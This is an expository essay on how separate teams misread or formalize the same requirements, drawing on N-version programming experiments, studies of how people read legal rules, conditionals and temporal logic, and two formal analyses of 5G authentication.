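Bishop was doubtful about using several specifications routinely. He accepted that fairly formal notations reduce omissions and ambiguities, but saw a risk that the specifications would not be equivalent. He thought that in practice developers would choose one good method unless they could prove the specifications mathematically equivalent. Such differences are a nuisance to somebody building several working programs, but they are useful to somebody looking for misreadings.

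### Mistakes that began in the requirements

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) removed most other sources of error. Three experienced teams, in England, Norway and Finland, programmed a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor, using two specifications and two programming languages. When the researchers ran the three programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or an ambiguity in the requirements specification, and none came from the design.

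There were seven such faults, five in only one program and two in two programs, which makes nine mistakes in all. Comparing each mistake with the work of the other two teams gives 18 comparisons, and in four of them the other team had made the same mistake. The chance that a given second team repeated a misreading was therefore about 22%. This estimate is very rough because there were so few faults, but it is close to the 20% among the English readers in Korea. It is also much higher than the 1.8% chance that a second launch program failed when the first had, although that figure is based on failing inputs rather than faults.

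The true figure for PODS may be higher, because comparing programs with each other cannot reveal a fault that all of them contain. A follow-up project reran the comparison and found a fault that the original "perfect" programs shared. Bishop attributes it to an incorrect acceptance test, which the finished programs had passed.

Comparing the programs' results in the follow-up revealed 31 of 33 faults. One of the remaining two was a small computational error within the permitted tolerance, and the other might not have been a fault under what Bishop calls a quite reasonable interpretation of the specification. In similar trials elsewhere, comparison found only 18 of 27 faults among the launch programs and 123 of 270 in another application. Bishop suspects that the procedure accounts for part of the difference. In the PODS follow-up, the researchers analysed all three programs whenever they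 found a discrepancy. In the other trials, a fault counted as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, which left out cases where two programs made the same mistake and outvoted the correct one.

The same follow-up switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the PODS programs to measure how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Most of the pairs that did so far more often than independence predicts came from known problems in the requirements specification.

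### Twenty programs, then thirty-four

In 1985 the NASA Langley Research Center sponsored a much larger experiment at four American universities. Twenty two-person teams of graduate students each wrote a program to estimate the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors. Some of the sensors may be broken, and the program has to work out which ones to ignore. The first version of the specification contained errors and ambiguities, which the organizers corrected while the teams were working.

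*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults from the system tests. Only seven were similar faults that several programs shared, but these affected as many as 14 of the 20 programs. Most were trivial, and proper testing of the individual programs would have found them. Two were difficult to find, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

A fault in 14 of 20 programs is a serious problem for anyone who relies on agreement between programs. If the 14 programs behave alike, 106 of the 190 possible pairs would agree on the point concerned, and both programs would be wrong in 91 of those pairs. Comparing larger groups helps because they are more likely to include one of the six correct programs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* estimates that testing programs in pairs could have eliminated about 90% of all the faults, and that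 testing them in fives could have detected four of the seven similar faults.

Mladen Vouk, who worked on the project, and a colleague give a formula for how often comparison exposes a shared fault, and it applies to misreadings as well as to programming errors. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, consider a fault that all versions contain. Let p be the probability that the fault makes them fail on a random test, and let γ be the probability that they then all give the same answer. One test exposes the fault with probability

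p(1 − γ).

Take p = 0.005. If the wrong answers always differ, about 600 random tests give a 95% chance of exposing the fault. If they match nine times out of ten, it takes about 6,000 tests, and if they always match, no number of tests is enough. A misread requirement seems more likely than a coding slip to give the same wrong answer in every program, since each program correctly does what its programmers wrongly believed it should do.

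In 2002 researchers in Hong Kong set the same problem again. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, compare the two experiments. In Hong Kong, 34 teams of four undergraduates worked from the mature specification, in which they found few faults. After acceptance testing, only four of the programs failed on any of 100,000 random inputs. Two programs failed together 57 times, and there were no failures of three or more together. In about 920,000 tests of the NASA programs, two had failed together 21,173 times and three or more 372 times.

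Cai and colleagues give the better specification as one reason for the difference, along with better programming courses and a more orderly development process. The teams were also larger and wrote in C instead of Pascal. Because all of these changed at once, the experiment cannot show how much the specification contributed.

Some faults from the NASA experiment did not recur in the Hong Kong experiment. Cai and colleagues think that ambiguous or wrong statements in the first specification may have caused some of these, such as calls to one procedure in the wrong place. Other faults recurred even though the specification had been rewritten. Eleven of the 20 NASA teams and four of the 34 Hong Kong teams left out the step that cuts each sensor reading to 12 bits by keeping only the remainder after division by 4,096. The most common fault in Hong Kong, found in 13 programs, concerned the display,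 although the specification clearly stated the algorithm for it. Cai and colleagues suggest that programmers paid little attention to the display because it looked easy and unimportant.

Classifying faults by origin is less certain than the numbers suggest. Cai and colleagues attribute a wrong threshold in the test for broken sensors to a misunderstanding of the specification, and in the next paragraph to a lack of knowledge about the application or the programming language. Both could be true, because an unclear sentence may mislead one team but not another that knows the subject well enough to guess what it means.

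### Whether the single document is to blame

Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, says in *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, June 2026) that people often suggest a shared specification as a significant cause of common mistakes, but that he knows of no published studies.

Taken literally, the remark leaves out some work. Yoo and Seong tested almost exactly this and found that programmers who shared an English or Petri net specification made more of the same errors than programmers who did not. Researchers on PODS and the four-university project traced particular shared faults to specific defects in the specification's text, though neither project varied the specification to test this. In the KFK reactor experiment, specification faults were the most likely to survive acceptance testing, and there were ten cases in which two of the three programs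 shared a fault.

Jones is right, however, that a good experiment is missing. It would give some programmers a single specification, give others several specifications by different authors, and count the shared mistakes in each group. None of the experiments described here did that. Kelly and Avizienis, and Yoo and Seong, had one author write every version. Ramamoorthy and colleagues developed two specifications independently, but two are too few to estimate how often separate authors misread a requirement in the same way. There is good evidence that an ambiguous text leads several readers to the same mistake, but very little on how much a second author would help.

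### What answering questions does to independence

Most organizers of these experiments let the programmers ask questions. An answer can clear up an ambiguity before it causes errors. But if every team receives the same answer, they all adopt the reading of the person who gave it, and their agreement on that point is no longer evidence that the reading is right.

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, uses both rules that isolate the teams and a communication protocol to keep their work as independent as possible. In the form that Bishop describes, a coordinator who learns of a problem in the specification sends a revision to all teams and checks that each has acted on it. This work can become overwhelming. In the four-university project, the teams asked an average of 150 questions each, about 3,000 in total. In a later flight-control experiment with a better initial specification,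 they asked only 11 per team.

Programmers can also fail to act on corrections to a specification. In UCLA's experiment with six programming languages, Bishop reports that only two of the 93 faults were both related to the specification and shared between programs. They were caused by illegible text and a failure to respond to a change in the specification, not by subtle misreadings.

Refusing to answer questions also has a drawback. In the Korean experiment, each of the three ambiguities misled three of the four English readers, and a single question about any of them might have prevented that error.

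A small calculation gives an idea of when it is better to answer. Suppose that 30% of teams would misread a certain requirement, always in the same way, and that two teams are working on it. If neither asks, both misread it with probability 0.09 and nobody notices. They disagree with probability 0.42, and then go to the coordinator, who gives a wrong answer with probability q. The final reading is wrong with probability

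0.09 + 0.42q.

If one team asks at the start and both follow the answer, the final reading is wrong with probability q, so answering early is better if q is below 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. The person who wrote the requirement should easily be wrong less often than that when asked what it means. A coordinator who didn't write it may not be, and comparing the teams' formalizations won't expose a wrong answer that both teams followed.

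Organizers can get some of both benefits by delaying questions to the author. The formalizers first write down their readings and any doubts without help, and the organizers send questions to the author only after comparing the results. The comparison then still measures how people read the original text, and the author's answers settle the disagreements. This is more practical for a formalization of a few lines than for a program that takes ten weeks to write.

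Neither order helps with an ambiguity that nobody notices, because a reader who sees only the wrong meaning of a sentence has no reason to ask about it. The teams in the four-university project asked about 3,000 questions, but ambiguities in the specification still caused the two most difficult faults that their programs shared.

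## How people read the same rule: a speed limit, the word "if" and temporal logic

People who read an ambiguous sentence often settle on the first meaning that comes to mind without noticing that there are others. Researchers who study requirements call this subconscious disambiguation. The author may also have had only one meaning in mind, in which case neither of them brings up the ambiguity.

Translating the sentence into logic doesn't necessarily reveal its ambiguity. Exact notation forces the formalizer to write something definite, but someone who sees only one meaning will write that one down.

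The value of comparing formalizations therefore depends on whether readers of an ambiguous text interpret it in different ways or all misread it in the same way. Studies of people reading rules and formulas have found both.

### Measuring ambiguity by the spread of answers

Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg, whose writing on requirements did much to draw attention to subconscious disambiguation, used a poll to detect it. They gave people a vaguely worded transportation problem and one minute to think of a solution. Each person then wrote down the estimated cost of manufacturing the device they had in mind. Among roughly a thousand people, the estimates ran from $10 to $1.5 billion. Gause and Weinberg proposed the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, here 150 million, as a measure of ambiguity. If everyone had imagined the same device, the estimates would still have varied, but by far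 less.

The poll is quick, and nobody taking part needs to notice that the problem is ambiguous. But the ratio is crude because it depends only on the two most extreme answers, and some of the spread comes from people estimating costs badly.

The more serious weakness is that estimates can lie close together either because the problem was clear and everyone understood it or because everyone misunderstood it in the same way. If everybody pictures a bicycle when the client wants a ferry, for example, the estimates will still have a narrow spread.

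A larger poll can reveal the problem only if some readers see the other meaning. If 80% of readers take the popular reading, five readers will all take it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and it takes 14 readers to have a 95% chance that at least one disagrees. If 98% take it, it takes 149.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits.

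A speed limit looks about as clear as a law can be. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that speeding is a strict-liability offence, so a program only has to compare the driver's speed with the limit, without working out what the driver knew or intended.

According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They received speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, along with a realistic set of speed limits, and had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They also wrote a detailed specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney checked, and the researchers explained it orally to one of the groups.

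Although the programmers all had exact figures for the speeds and limits, their programs issued different numbers of tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers attributed the differences to the assumptions and legal interpretations the programmers had to make. For example, the programmers had to decide whether to tolerate minor infractions, and whether to count each speed reading above the limit as a separate offence or a continuous stretch of speeding as one.

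A made-up drive shows how much these choices matter. A car records its speed once a second in a 30 mph zone. It goes 33 mph for 40 seconds, slows below the limit, and then goes 38 mph for 20 seconds.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for every reading above the limit | 60 |
| One ticket for every continuous stretch above the limit | 2 |
| The same, but allowing 5 mph over | 1 |
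| The same, but allowing 10 mph over | 0 |

Any two of these programs disagree on this drive, so comparing them would catch the difference. But on a drive with a single stretch at 45 mph, the last three would each issue one ticket. A solver would search for a drive on which the programs disagree, instead of relying on the one commute the researchers recorded.

None of the 52 programmers necessarily misread the law. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so the legislature had no reason to say how many offences a thousand readings make. The researchers concluded that someone with rule-making authority should settle such details, and they recommended a specification and thorough testing. A specification will make the programs more alike, but they will then share its author's decisions, as with the SCR tables in the Korean experiment.

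Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All of them said no except one, who would have agreed in return for a secret exemption. This is probably partly because they disliked the idea of being caught every time. But their answers also suggest that many of them had written a rule they didn't consider reasonable once they thought about its effects. That is a reason to show formalizers, as well as authors, what their formalizations would do.

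### A bankruptcy law that several teams misread alike

Readers interpreted the speed limit in different ways, but a longer legal text led several teams to the same mistake. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to write a program that determines whether the extract applies to a user. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

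Bankruptcy normally releases people from their debts, but the extract lists exceptions. Child support, alimony and debts arising from fraud survive, and so do student debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts apply these rules to each debt separately, and Escher and colleagues say nobody disputes this. A person who owes money because of fraud still owes it after bankruptcy, whether or not they also have a student loan.

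Several teams instead believed that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan, apparently because they applied the hardship exception to the person instead of the individual debt. In one team, one computer scientist asked whether the law really meant this. The other replied that it didn't seem right, but it was what the text seemed to say.

If these teams had been writing logic, a shared vocabulary could have made the correct reading impossible to express. The variables "has a debt from fraud" and "has a student loan" describe the person, so a formalizer who has only those two can't specify which debt the hardship exception applies to.

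The doubt in that conversation was useful evidence, but it was missing from the finished program. If formalizers had to submit their doubts along with their formulas, the author would have something to check even where the formulas agree.

Escher and colleagues trace many of the errors to the computer scientists' training. Participants from the same discipline tended to approach the task the same way at first. The computer scientists mostly thought the task was simple and the words alone determined the meaning. They spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 for the law students. One computer scientist looked up "dependents", found the definition used in tax law, and didn't realize that bankruptcy law has its own.

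Adding a lawyer didn't solve the problem, since the mixed teams' programs also gave mostly incorrect advice. But the lawyer and the computer scientist in those teams wrote one program together, often without understanding each other's approach. The study didn't test having them formalize the law separately and then compare the results. Doing so would at least have turned some of their unspoken differences into distinguishing examples.

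### "If" and "if and only if"

Both of these experiments used programs, which involve many decisions. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, looked at single sentences. One of their examples is "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown". Write e for "the system detects an error" and m for "the system shows the message". The sentence has two common readings:

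- e is sufficient for m: whenever e holds, m holds. The sentence doesn't say what happens when there is no error.
- e is also necessary for m: m holds if and only if e holds. Without an error, the system must not show the message.

A solver will separate these two readings at once by returning a system that shows the message when there is no error.

Fischbach and colleagues surveyed people who write, check or implement requirements in industry, and 104 of them completed the questionnaire. Each person read the same 12 sentences. Four came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, a system the researchers expected everybody to understand. Four came from NASA and European Space Agency documents about systems that few participants would know. The last four repeated the car-door sentences but replaced the events with abstract names such as "event A". Each set used "if", "when",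 "while" and "after" in one sentence each.

For each sentence, the participants said what happens if the condition does not occur. In 51% of the answers, they said that the sentence didn't define this, which makes the condition only sufficient. In 46.9%, they said that the consequence does not occur either, which makes the condition necessary too. In the remaining 2.1%, they said that the consequence occurs anyway, an option the researchers had included to catch careless reading. The split did not vary significantly with experience, so choosing senior readers would not have removed the disagreement.

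How often two readers agree depends on the sentence. In the clearest case, an "if" sentence from the space documents, 80% of readers took the condition to be only sufficient. If the other 20% all took it to be necessary as well, two readers chosen at random would agree 68% of the time, and 5.9% of their agreements would be on the minority reading. These figures are the same as for two independent formalizers who each err 20% of the time.

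Agreement between readers is therefore good evidence if the author meant the popular reading, but 94% of the agreements are wrong if the author meant the minority reading. The readers disagree 32% of the time in both cases. Fischbach and colleagues had no gold reading, so they could not say which readings were wrong. They argued that practitioners' understanding of a sentence should determine how to formalize it.

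On the other 11 sentences, readers divided more or less evenly. Two readers of such a sentence agree about half the time, and about half of their agreements are wrong, whatever the author meant. A single reader is wrong just as often. Comparing two readings is still useful, because when they differ, the sentence goes back to the author.

The survey probably overstates how much formalizers would disagree. Its questions were directly about the case where the condition fails and offered both answers, which drew attention to a reading that many people would otherwise have missed. Formalizers working alone get no such prompt, and most have learned in a logic course to translate "if" as "is sufficient for". They might therefore agree on that reading far more often than the participants did, even when the requirement's author meant the other one.

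### When the consequence should happen

The participants also said when the consequence occurs. Across all the sentences, they said it occurs at the same time as the condition in 29.8% of answers, immediately afterwards in 20.1% and at some indefinite later point in 37.1%. In the other 13%, they said that timing was irrelevant.

Of the sentences for which Fischbach and colleagues give counts, a "when" sentence about the car door divided readers most evenly. Of 104 readers, 34 chose "at the same time", 43 chose "immediately afterwards", 19 chose "at some later point" and 8 said timing was irrelevant. Of the 5,356 possible pairs of readers, 1,663 agree, or 31%. If the intended meaning was "immediately afterwards", 46% of the pairs that agree share the wrong interpretation. Comparing the two readers' interpretations would still expose the ambiguity in more than two thirds of all pairs.

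Participants disagreed less about "while", which most took to mean "at the same time". Their answers varied most for "if" and "when". About 94% of the participants worked in Germany, and German uses one word, *wenn*, for both "if" and "when", which may have contributed to the variation. Native English speakers might answer differently.

The same 104 people read both the car-door sentences and their abstract copies. For the "after" sentence about the door, 67 said the consequence follows immediately, but for the copy with abstract events, 83 said it follows at some indefinite point. The grammar was the same, so the participants must have used what they knew about car doors to fill in the timing.

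Outsiders to the subject may therefore agree on a reading that insiders would reject. If 80% of outsiders choose "at some indefinite point", two of them will both choose it 64% of the time. An insider might disagree with them, but would share the industry's unexamined assumptions. This supports choosing formalizers with different knowledge of the subject, as well as different training in logic.

People disagreed about whether the condition was necessary even when they knew the subject. In 54.3% of answers about the car door, they called it necessary, while in 55% of answers about the abstract copies, they called it only sufficient. Fischbach and colleagues found the difference statistically significant but small. Their test treats the 1,248 answers as independent, although each person gave 12, so it probably overstates the significance.

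Fischbach and colleagues mention one guideline for writing requirements that treats every conditional as "if and only if". Formalizers who all applied this convention would agree on how to read "if", and their reading would be right when the person who wrote the requirements followed it too. If the writer had never heard of it, the formalizers would still agree, but some of their formulas would be wrong.

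A better remedy is to ask the requirement's author about the negative case every time, even when the formalizers agree, because the answer can reveal a misreading they all share. Fischbach and colleagues suggest generating tests for what happens when the condition fails and asking whether they are valid. *Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements* (2022) describes a tool that can generate tests for either reading. For the error message, the "if and only if" reading adds a test in which there is no error and the system must not show the message. The requirement's author only has to accept or reject that test.

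### Clear English, misleading notation

Even a formalizer who understands the requirement can write the wrong formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied such mistakes in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about how a system changes over time. LTL treats a system's behaviour as an endless sequence of states, called a trace. "Always P" means P holds in the current state and every later one, "eventually P" means P holds in the current state or some later one, and "next P" means P holds in the following state.

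In 2020, Greenman and colleagues had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, which helped the researchers find questions that people often get wrong. They then tested three more groups. Most of the questions were about a panel of coloured lights or, in 2022, a toy locomotive.

| Group | People | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
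| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

The researchers all had some experience with LTL, and most worked at least partly in formal verification. They still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong when translating from English into LTL, the same task a formalizer has.

One question asked for a formula that says the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A common wrong answer was

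eventually (red AND next always NOT red).

It seems to say that the light comes on at some point and then stays off. But consider this trace:

off, on, off, on, off, off, off, …

The light is on in the fourth state and never again, so the formula is true. Yet the light has been on twice. The people who wrote the formula seem to have expected "eventually" to pick out the first state in which the light is on, whereas it accepts any state that fits. A correct formula also requires the light to be off before that state:

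(NOT red) until (red AND next always NOT red).

Greenman and colleagues found the same misunderstanding of "eventually" in answers from 12 students in 2021, three students in 2022 and four researchers, and also in a published robotics paper. They began the study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience seemed to notice.

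They distinguish between mistakes and misconceptions. Somebody can make a mistake because they are tired or click on the wrong box, while a misconception is a wrong idea about the subject. Two people's mistakes will seldom match, but two people with the same misconception may well write equivalent wrong formulas. Their formulas can still differ, because a formula can go wrong in several ways. Different misconceptions can also produce equivalent formulas.

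When people wrote formulas, their errors were fairly spread out. The most common was to leave out an "always", or occasionally to add one, and it affected 47 of the 285 answers from the students in 2021. Take the sentence "Whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state". The correct formula is

always (red IMPLIES next NOT red).

Without "always", the formula applies only to the first state. If the light is off in that state, it can turn on afterwards and stay on forever. Two people who both leave out "always" will write the same wrong formula. But most errors were of other kinds, so comparing formulas would have caught many of them.

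### Testing whether the wording or the notation was at fault

Comparing the rounds of this study also gives a rough test of where the errors came from. In 2021, 18 of the students' 285 answers were correct for a reasonable reading of the English that Greenman and colleagues had not intended. For example, the researchers used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students took it to mean that the light is off now and comes on later. After the researchers reworded some of the questions, none of the 55 answers in 2022 had this problem, compared with about three expected at the 2021 rate.

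Errors with "always" persisted, affecting 16% of the students' answers in 2021 and 18% in 2022. This fits the idea that rewording the English corrects misreadings of it but not misunderstandings of the logic. The evidence is limited because the 2022 group was small and its questions were about a locomotive instead of lights.

Changing the notation can help with misunderstandings of the logic. The students in 2021 used a language in which the word for "next" was "after". In English, "after" connects two events, and some students used it that way, writing the equivalent of "red after not red". The language treated a space between two terms as "and", so the students got a valid formula with the wrong meaning and no error message. For 2022, Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state", and their data suggest that this helped. The board responsible for Alloy, the modelling tool on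 which the language is based, also agreed that a space alone would no longer mean "and".

People who formalize a requirement in different languages may make different mistakes, as the readers of English and Petri nets did in the Korean experiment. A solver can still compare their formulas after translating them into a common form.

### Reading the formula back

A natural way to check a formalization is to have a second person read it and say in English what it means. This works only if the reader understands the notation. In LTL, "P until Q" requires Q to happen eventually, so "red until blue" is false if the red light stays on forever and the blue light never comes on. Nine of the 11 students in 2022 and about half of the students in 2021 thought that the second event didn't have to happen.

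Nine of the 11 students shared a misconception about "until". Of the 55 possible pairs of students, 36 consist of two who have it and only one consists of two who don't. If two of these students agreed about what "until" requires, they would almost certainly be wrong, and a majority vote would be wrong too. Only two of the 29 researchers showed signs of the misconception in each type of reading question, so experience does seem to help here.

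A correct formula can also hide a misconception. In "(P until Q) AND eventually Q", the second part is redundant because "until" already requires Q to happen eventually. Including it suggests that the writer thinks otherwise. An equivalence check will rightly accept the formula, but the writer may later misread somebody else's.

The survey of conditionals contains an example of its own. Fischbach and colleagues give a formula for the case where the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For the error message, it is

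always (NOT e IMPLIES NOT eventually m).

They explain it as meaning that if the error does not occur, the message does not occur either. Now take a system that has no error in the first state, detects one in the second and shows the message in the third. This is exactly what it should do. But there is no error in the first state, and the message appears later, so the formula is false. It forbids the message forever after any moment without an error. "If the error does not occur" refers to the whole run, whereas the formula checks each state separately. A formula closer to the explanation is

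(always NOT e) IMPLIES (always NOT m).

The slip doesn't affect the survey's results, which come from questions in plain English. A second formalizer who wrote the other formula would have exposed it. A simpler check is to use a solver to test whether the formula allows one ordinary run in which the system works properly. This would catch the error even if both formalizers had made it.

It is less reliable for formulas that allow too much. The wrong formula for the red light allows the light to come on once, as it should, so an ordinary run doesn't expose the mistake. Greenman and colleagues suggest asking people for traces that break a formula as well as traces that satisfy it. Someone trying to break "exactly one state" will probably try a light that comes on twice and find that the formula permits it.

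Testing the formula against the real system may not help either. Greenman and colleagues point out that the system and the formula can be wrong in the same way, so the tool finds no counterexample. An engineer who designs the light's controller with the same idea of "eventually" could build a light that comes on twice and prove that it meets its specification.

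## Two formal models of the 5G authentication standard

In 2018 two groups of specialists formalized the same part of the 5G mobile phone standard and disagreed about whether it keeps a session key secret. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the key stays secret unless the attacker has the subscriber's long-term key or controls the channel between the networks. *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA* (Cremers and Dehnel-Wild, 2019) reported an attack that needs neither. The disagreement came from a difference in detail between the models, not from one group misreading the standard. The second model described the network in more detail, which exposed something the standard had left unstated.

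### What the protocol does

When a phone connects to a mobile network, it has to show which subscriber it belongs to, and the subscriber's carrier has to confirm it. 5G-AKA (authentication and key agreement) is a protocol for doing this. The network the phone connects to is called the serving network, and the subscriber's carrier runs the home network. When the subscriber is roaming, these belong to different companies.

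The phone's SIM card and the home network share a long-term secret key, K, which the serving network never sees. A normal run goes roughly like this:

1. The phone encrypts the subscriber's identity so that only the home network can read it, and sends it to the serving network, which forwards it.
2. The home network looks up K and picks a random number. From these it computes a challenge, a hash of the correct response and a session key called the anchor key, and sends them to the serving network.
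3. The serving network passes the challenge to the phone, which uses K to compute the response and the same anchor key.
4. The serving network checks the response against the hash, and the home network confirms the result.

The keys that protect later traffic come from the anchor key, so anyone who holds an anchor key that the serving network associates with Alice can impersonate her.

The standards body 3GPP specifies the protocol in a document called TS 33.501. Basin and colleagues had to interpret 722 pages across four documents to formalize it. Both teams used Tamarin, a program that searches every possible run of a protocol, with any number of simultaneous sessions, for one that violates a given property. In Tamarin's model, the cryptography is unbreakable, and the attacker can read, block, alter and replay anything on a public channel but can't decrypt a message without its key.

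### Three parties or four

The standard divides the home network into components, two of which matter here. The authentication server deals with the serving network. The credential store holds K and often sits in specially protected hardware.

Basin and colleagues merged these components into one party because they thought very few security properties require the finer division. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild kept them separate because the 5G standard gives each component its own messages to send and receive, whereas the corresponding components in 4G had counted as one party. They also wanted to know what would happen if an attacker took over a single component.

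| | Basin and colleagues | Cremers and Dehnel-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Phone, serving network, home network | Phone, serving network, authentication server, credential store |
| Version of the standard | 15.1.0 (June 2018) | Draft 0.7.0 (December 2017) |
| Channel between the two networks | Secret, authentic, safe from tampering and replay | The same |
| Channel inside the home network | Does not exist in the model | The same protections as between networks |
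| Recovery when counters disagree | Included | Left out |
| Privacy | Analysed | Left out |

In some respects the three-party model was the more detailed of the two. The SIM card and the home network both keep a counter to detect replayed challenges, and Basin and colleagues modelled the procedure for resynchronising the counters. This revealed a way to track people. An attacker can replay an old challenge and recognise the phone it was made for, because that phone reports a counter error while any other phone reports an invalid challenge. The model by Cremers and Dehnel-Wild has no resynchronisation procedure, so analysing it can't reveal this attack. They thought that analysing one combined model was beyond the tools of the time.

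### How the sessions get confused

Suppose that Alice is the victim and that the attacker has a legitimate subscription, B, with the same carrier, and has extracted the secret key from its SIM card. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild describe the following attack:

1. The attacker records the encrypted identity that Alice's phone sends by radio.
2. The attacker replays it to a serving network, which opens a session in Alice's name. At about the same time, the attacker opens a second session as B.
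3. The authentication server asks the credential store for data for both sessions.
4. The credential store answers the request about B. Its answer contains the challenge, the expected response and a key, but no subscriber's identity and no reference to the request.
5. The authentication server has two open sessions and can't tell which one the answer belongs to. It attaches B's data to Alice's session.
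6. The serving network sends the challenge to the "phone" in Alice's session. This is the attacker, who knows B's secret key and so responds correctly.

The serving network now holds an anchor key that it treats as shared only with Alice, but the attacker has it too. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild think the attacker might be able to charge calls to her account, though not to decrypt her own traffic. The attack depends on the timing of two sessions, so it won't always work. The two researchers had no 5G equipment to try it on, and in their slides for *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA* (Dehnel-Wild and Cremers, 2019) they call it "very unlikely" in reality because real systems probably pair their messages correctly. They object that the specification didn't require correct pairing.

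In the three-party model, the home network receives an identity and computes the matching data itself. The authentication server and the credential store exchange no messages, so none can go to the wrong session, and Tamarin cannot find this attack in that model.

### What the standard required of the channels

Basin and colleagues found a similar confusion on the channel between the home network and the serving network. In the version they studied, the home network sends the anchor key first and the subscriber's identity in a later message. If the two networks are running two sessions at once, the serving network may combine the key from one with the identity from the other and bill the wrong subscriber.

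They traced this weakness to a March 2018 revision. Until then, the home network had sent the identity with the challenge. As far as they could tell, 3GPP separated the two so that the home network could wait for proof that the subscriber was present before revealing the identity to a possibly dishonest serving network. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild had modelled an earlier draft, so some of the difference between the two papers comes from changes to the standard.

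Basin and colleagues call the problem inside the home network "an entirely different concern" from their own. The two confusions occur in different places, but both arise because the standard didn't require either channel to match a response to its request. Both papers quote the relevant passage, with small differences between versions. It requires "confidentiality and/or integrity end-to-end between source and destination network" for certain parts of messages. The receiving network must be able to tell that the sending network is genuine, and the solution "shall cover prevention of replay attacks". A channel that meets these requirements can still deliver a genuine, fresh response to the wrong session.

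An engineer might well take the matching for granted. Basin and colleagues suspected that networks need it anyway to work reliably, and when they added it as an assumption, the failures caused by its absence disappeared.

The passage also refers to a source network and a destination network, but the authentication server and the credential store belong to the same network. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild still applied the requirements to the channel between the server and the store. The attack worked even under this reading, which favored the standard.

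The missing requirement must specify who chooses the session's number. A rule that said only "responses must carry the session's number" could be read as letting the phone choose a random number for each session, which every component would then copy into its messages. This would keep honest sessions from getting mixed up, but an attacker could deliberately use the same number in two sessions. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild therefore proposed that components inside the network choose the number.

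### A requirement they read differently

The standard requires the phone to authenticate the serving network through "implicit key authentication". It explains that the authentication comes from successfully using the keys in later procedures. The later use matters because an attacker can broadcast a false network name, which makes the phone derive a key that no real network has. The phone detects this only when it tries to use the key.

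Cremers and Dehnel-Wild tested whether the phone and the network agreed when the protocol ended, and recorded a violation, although they acknowledged that the standard explicitly excludes this case. Basin and colleagues tested for agreement both then and after an additional exchange in which each side confirms the key. Agreement holds after that exchange if responses are matched to requests, but they still criticized the standard for not clearly requiring phones to wait for the confirmation. Both teams recommended including the serving network's name in the part of the challenge that K authenticates.

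The two teams also filled some gaps in the same way. The standard never explicitly required the anchor key to be secret, and Basin and colleagues were surprised that it didn't require the phone and the serving network to agree on the key. Both teams added these requirements, as anyone trained in protocol analysis probably would have. Shared training helped here, since it is hard to imagine 3GPP wanting anything else.

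### How independent the teams were

The teams worked at different institutions and published separately, and Cremers and Dehnel-Wild describe the work as independent and concurrent. But David Basin, from one team, and Cas Cremers, from the other, had worked together before. They co-wrote a 2013 paper presenting Tamarin, worked on repairing an international authentication standard, and published a 2015 paper with Saša Radomirović on improving such standards. Both teams also took their definitions of authentication from the same 1997 paper by Gavin Lowe.

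Cremers and Dehnel-Wild took their model of a secure channel from earlier work by Basin, Radomirović and a third author. According to a footnote in their paper, their models grew out of three-party models of an earlier draft, from which the work of Basin and colleagues also seems to have developed.

Each team also knew of the other's results. Dehnel-Wild and Cremers (2018) announced the session confusion on 8 February 2018 in *Security vulnerability in 5G-AKA draft*, which Basin and colleagues cite. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild used their own model to confirm the problem of the false network name, but they credit Basin and colleagues with discovering it, so their confirmation adds less than a separate discovery would have.

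The most productive difference between the teams was therefore a modelling decision. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild used the same tool as the other team and had much of the same background, but they chose to study individual components, which gave their model a channel that the other model didn't have.

### What 3GPP did about it

Vodafone requested a change to the standard at a 3GPP meeting in late February 2018. Some members of the security group didn't think the standard was at fault, since equipment makers could add their own protections, but the group accepted that the confusion could arise. In April it wrote to the group responsible for core network protocols, describing how components could be "unable to correlate the different responses to the respective requests". It asked whether anything already prevented this and attached another carrier's proposed change, a more general version of the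 fix by Cremers and Dehnel-Wild.

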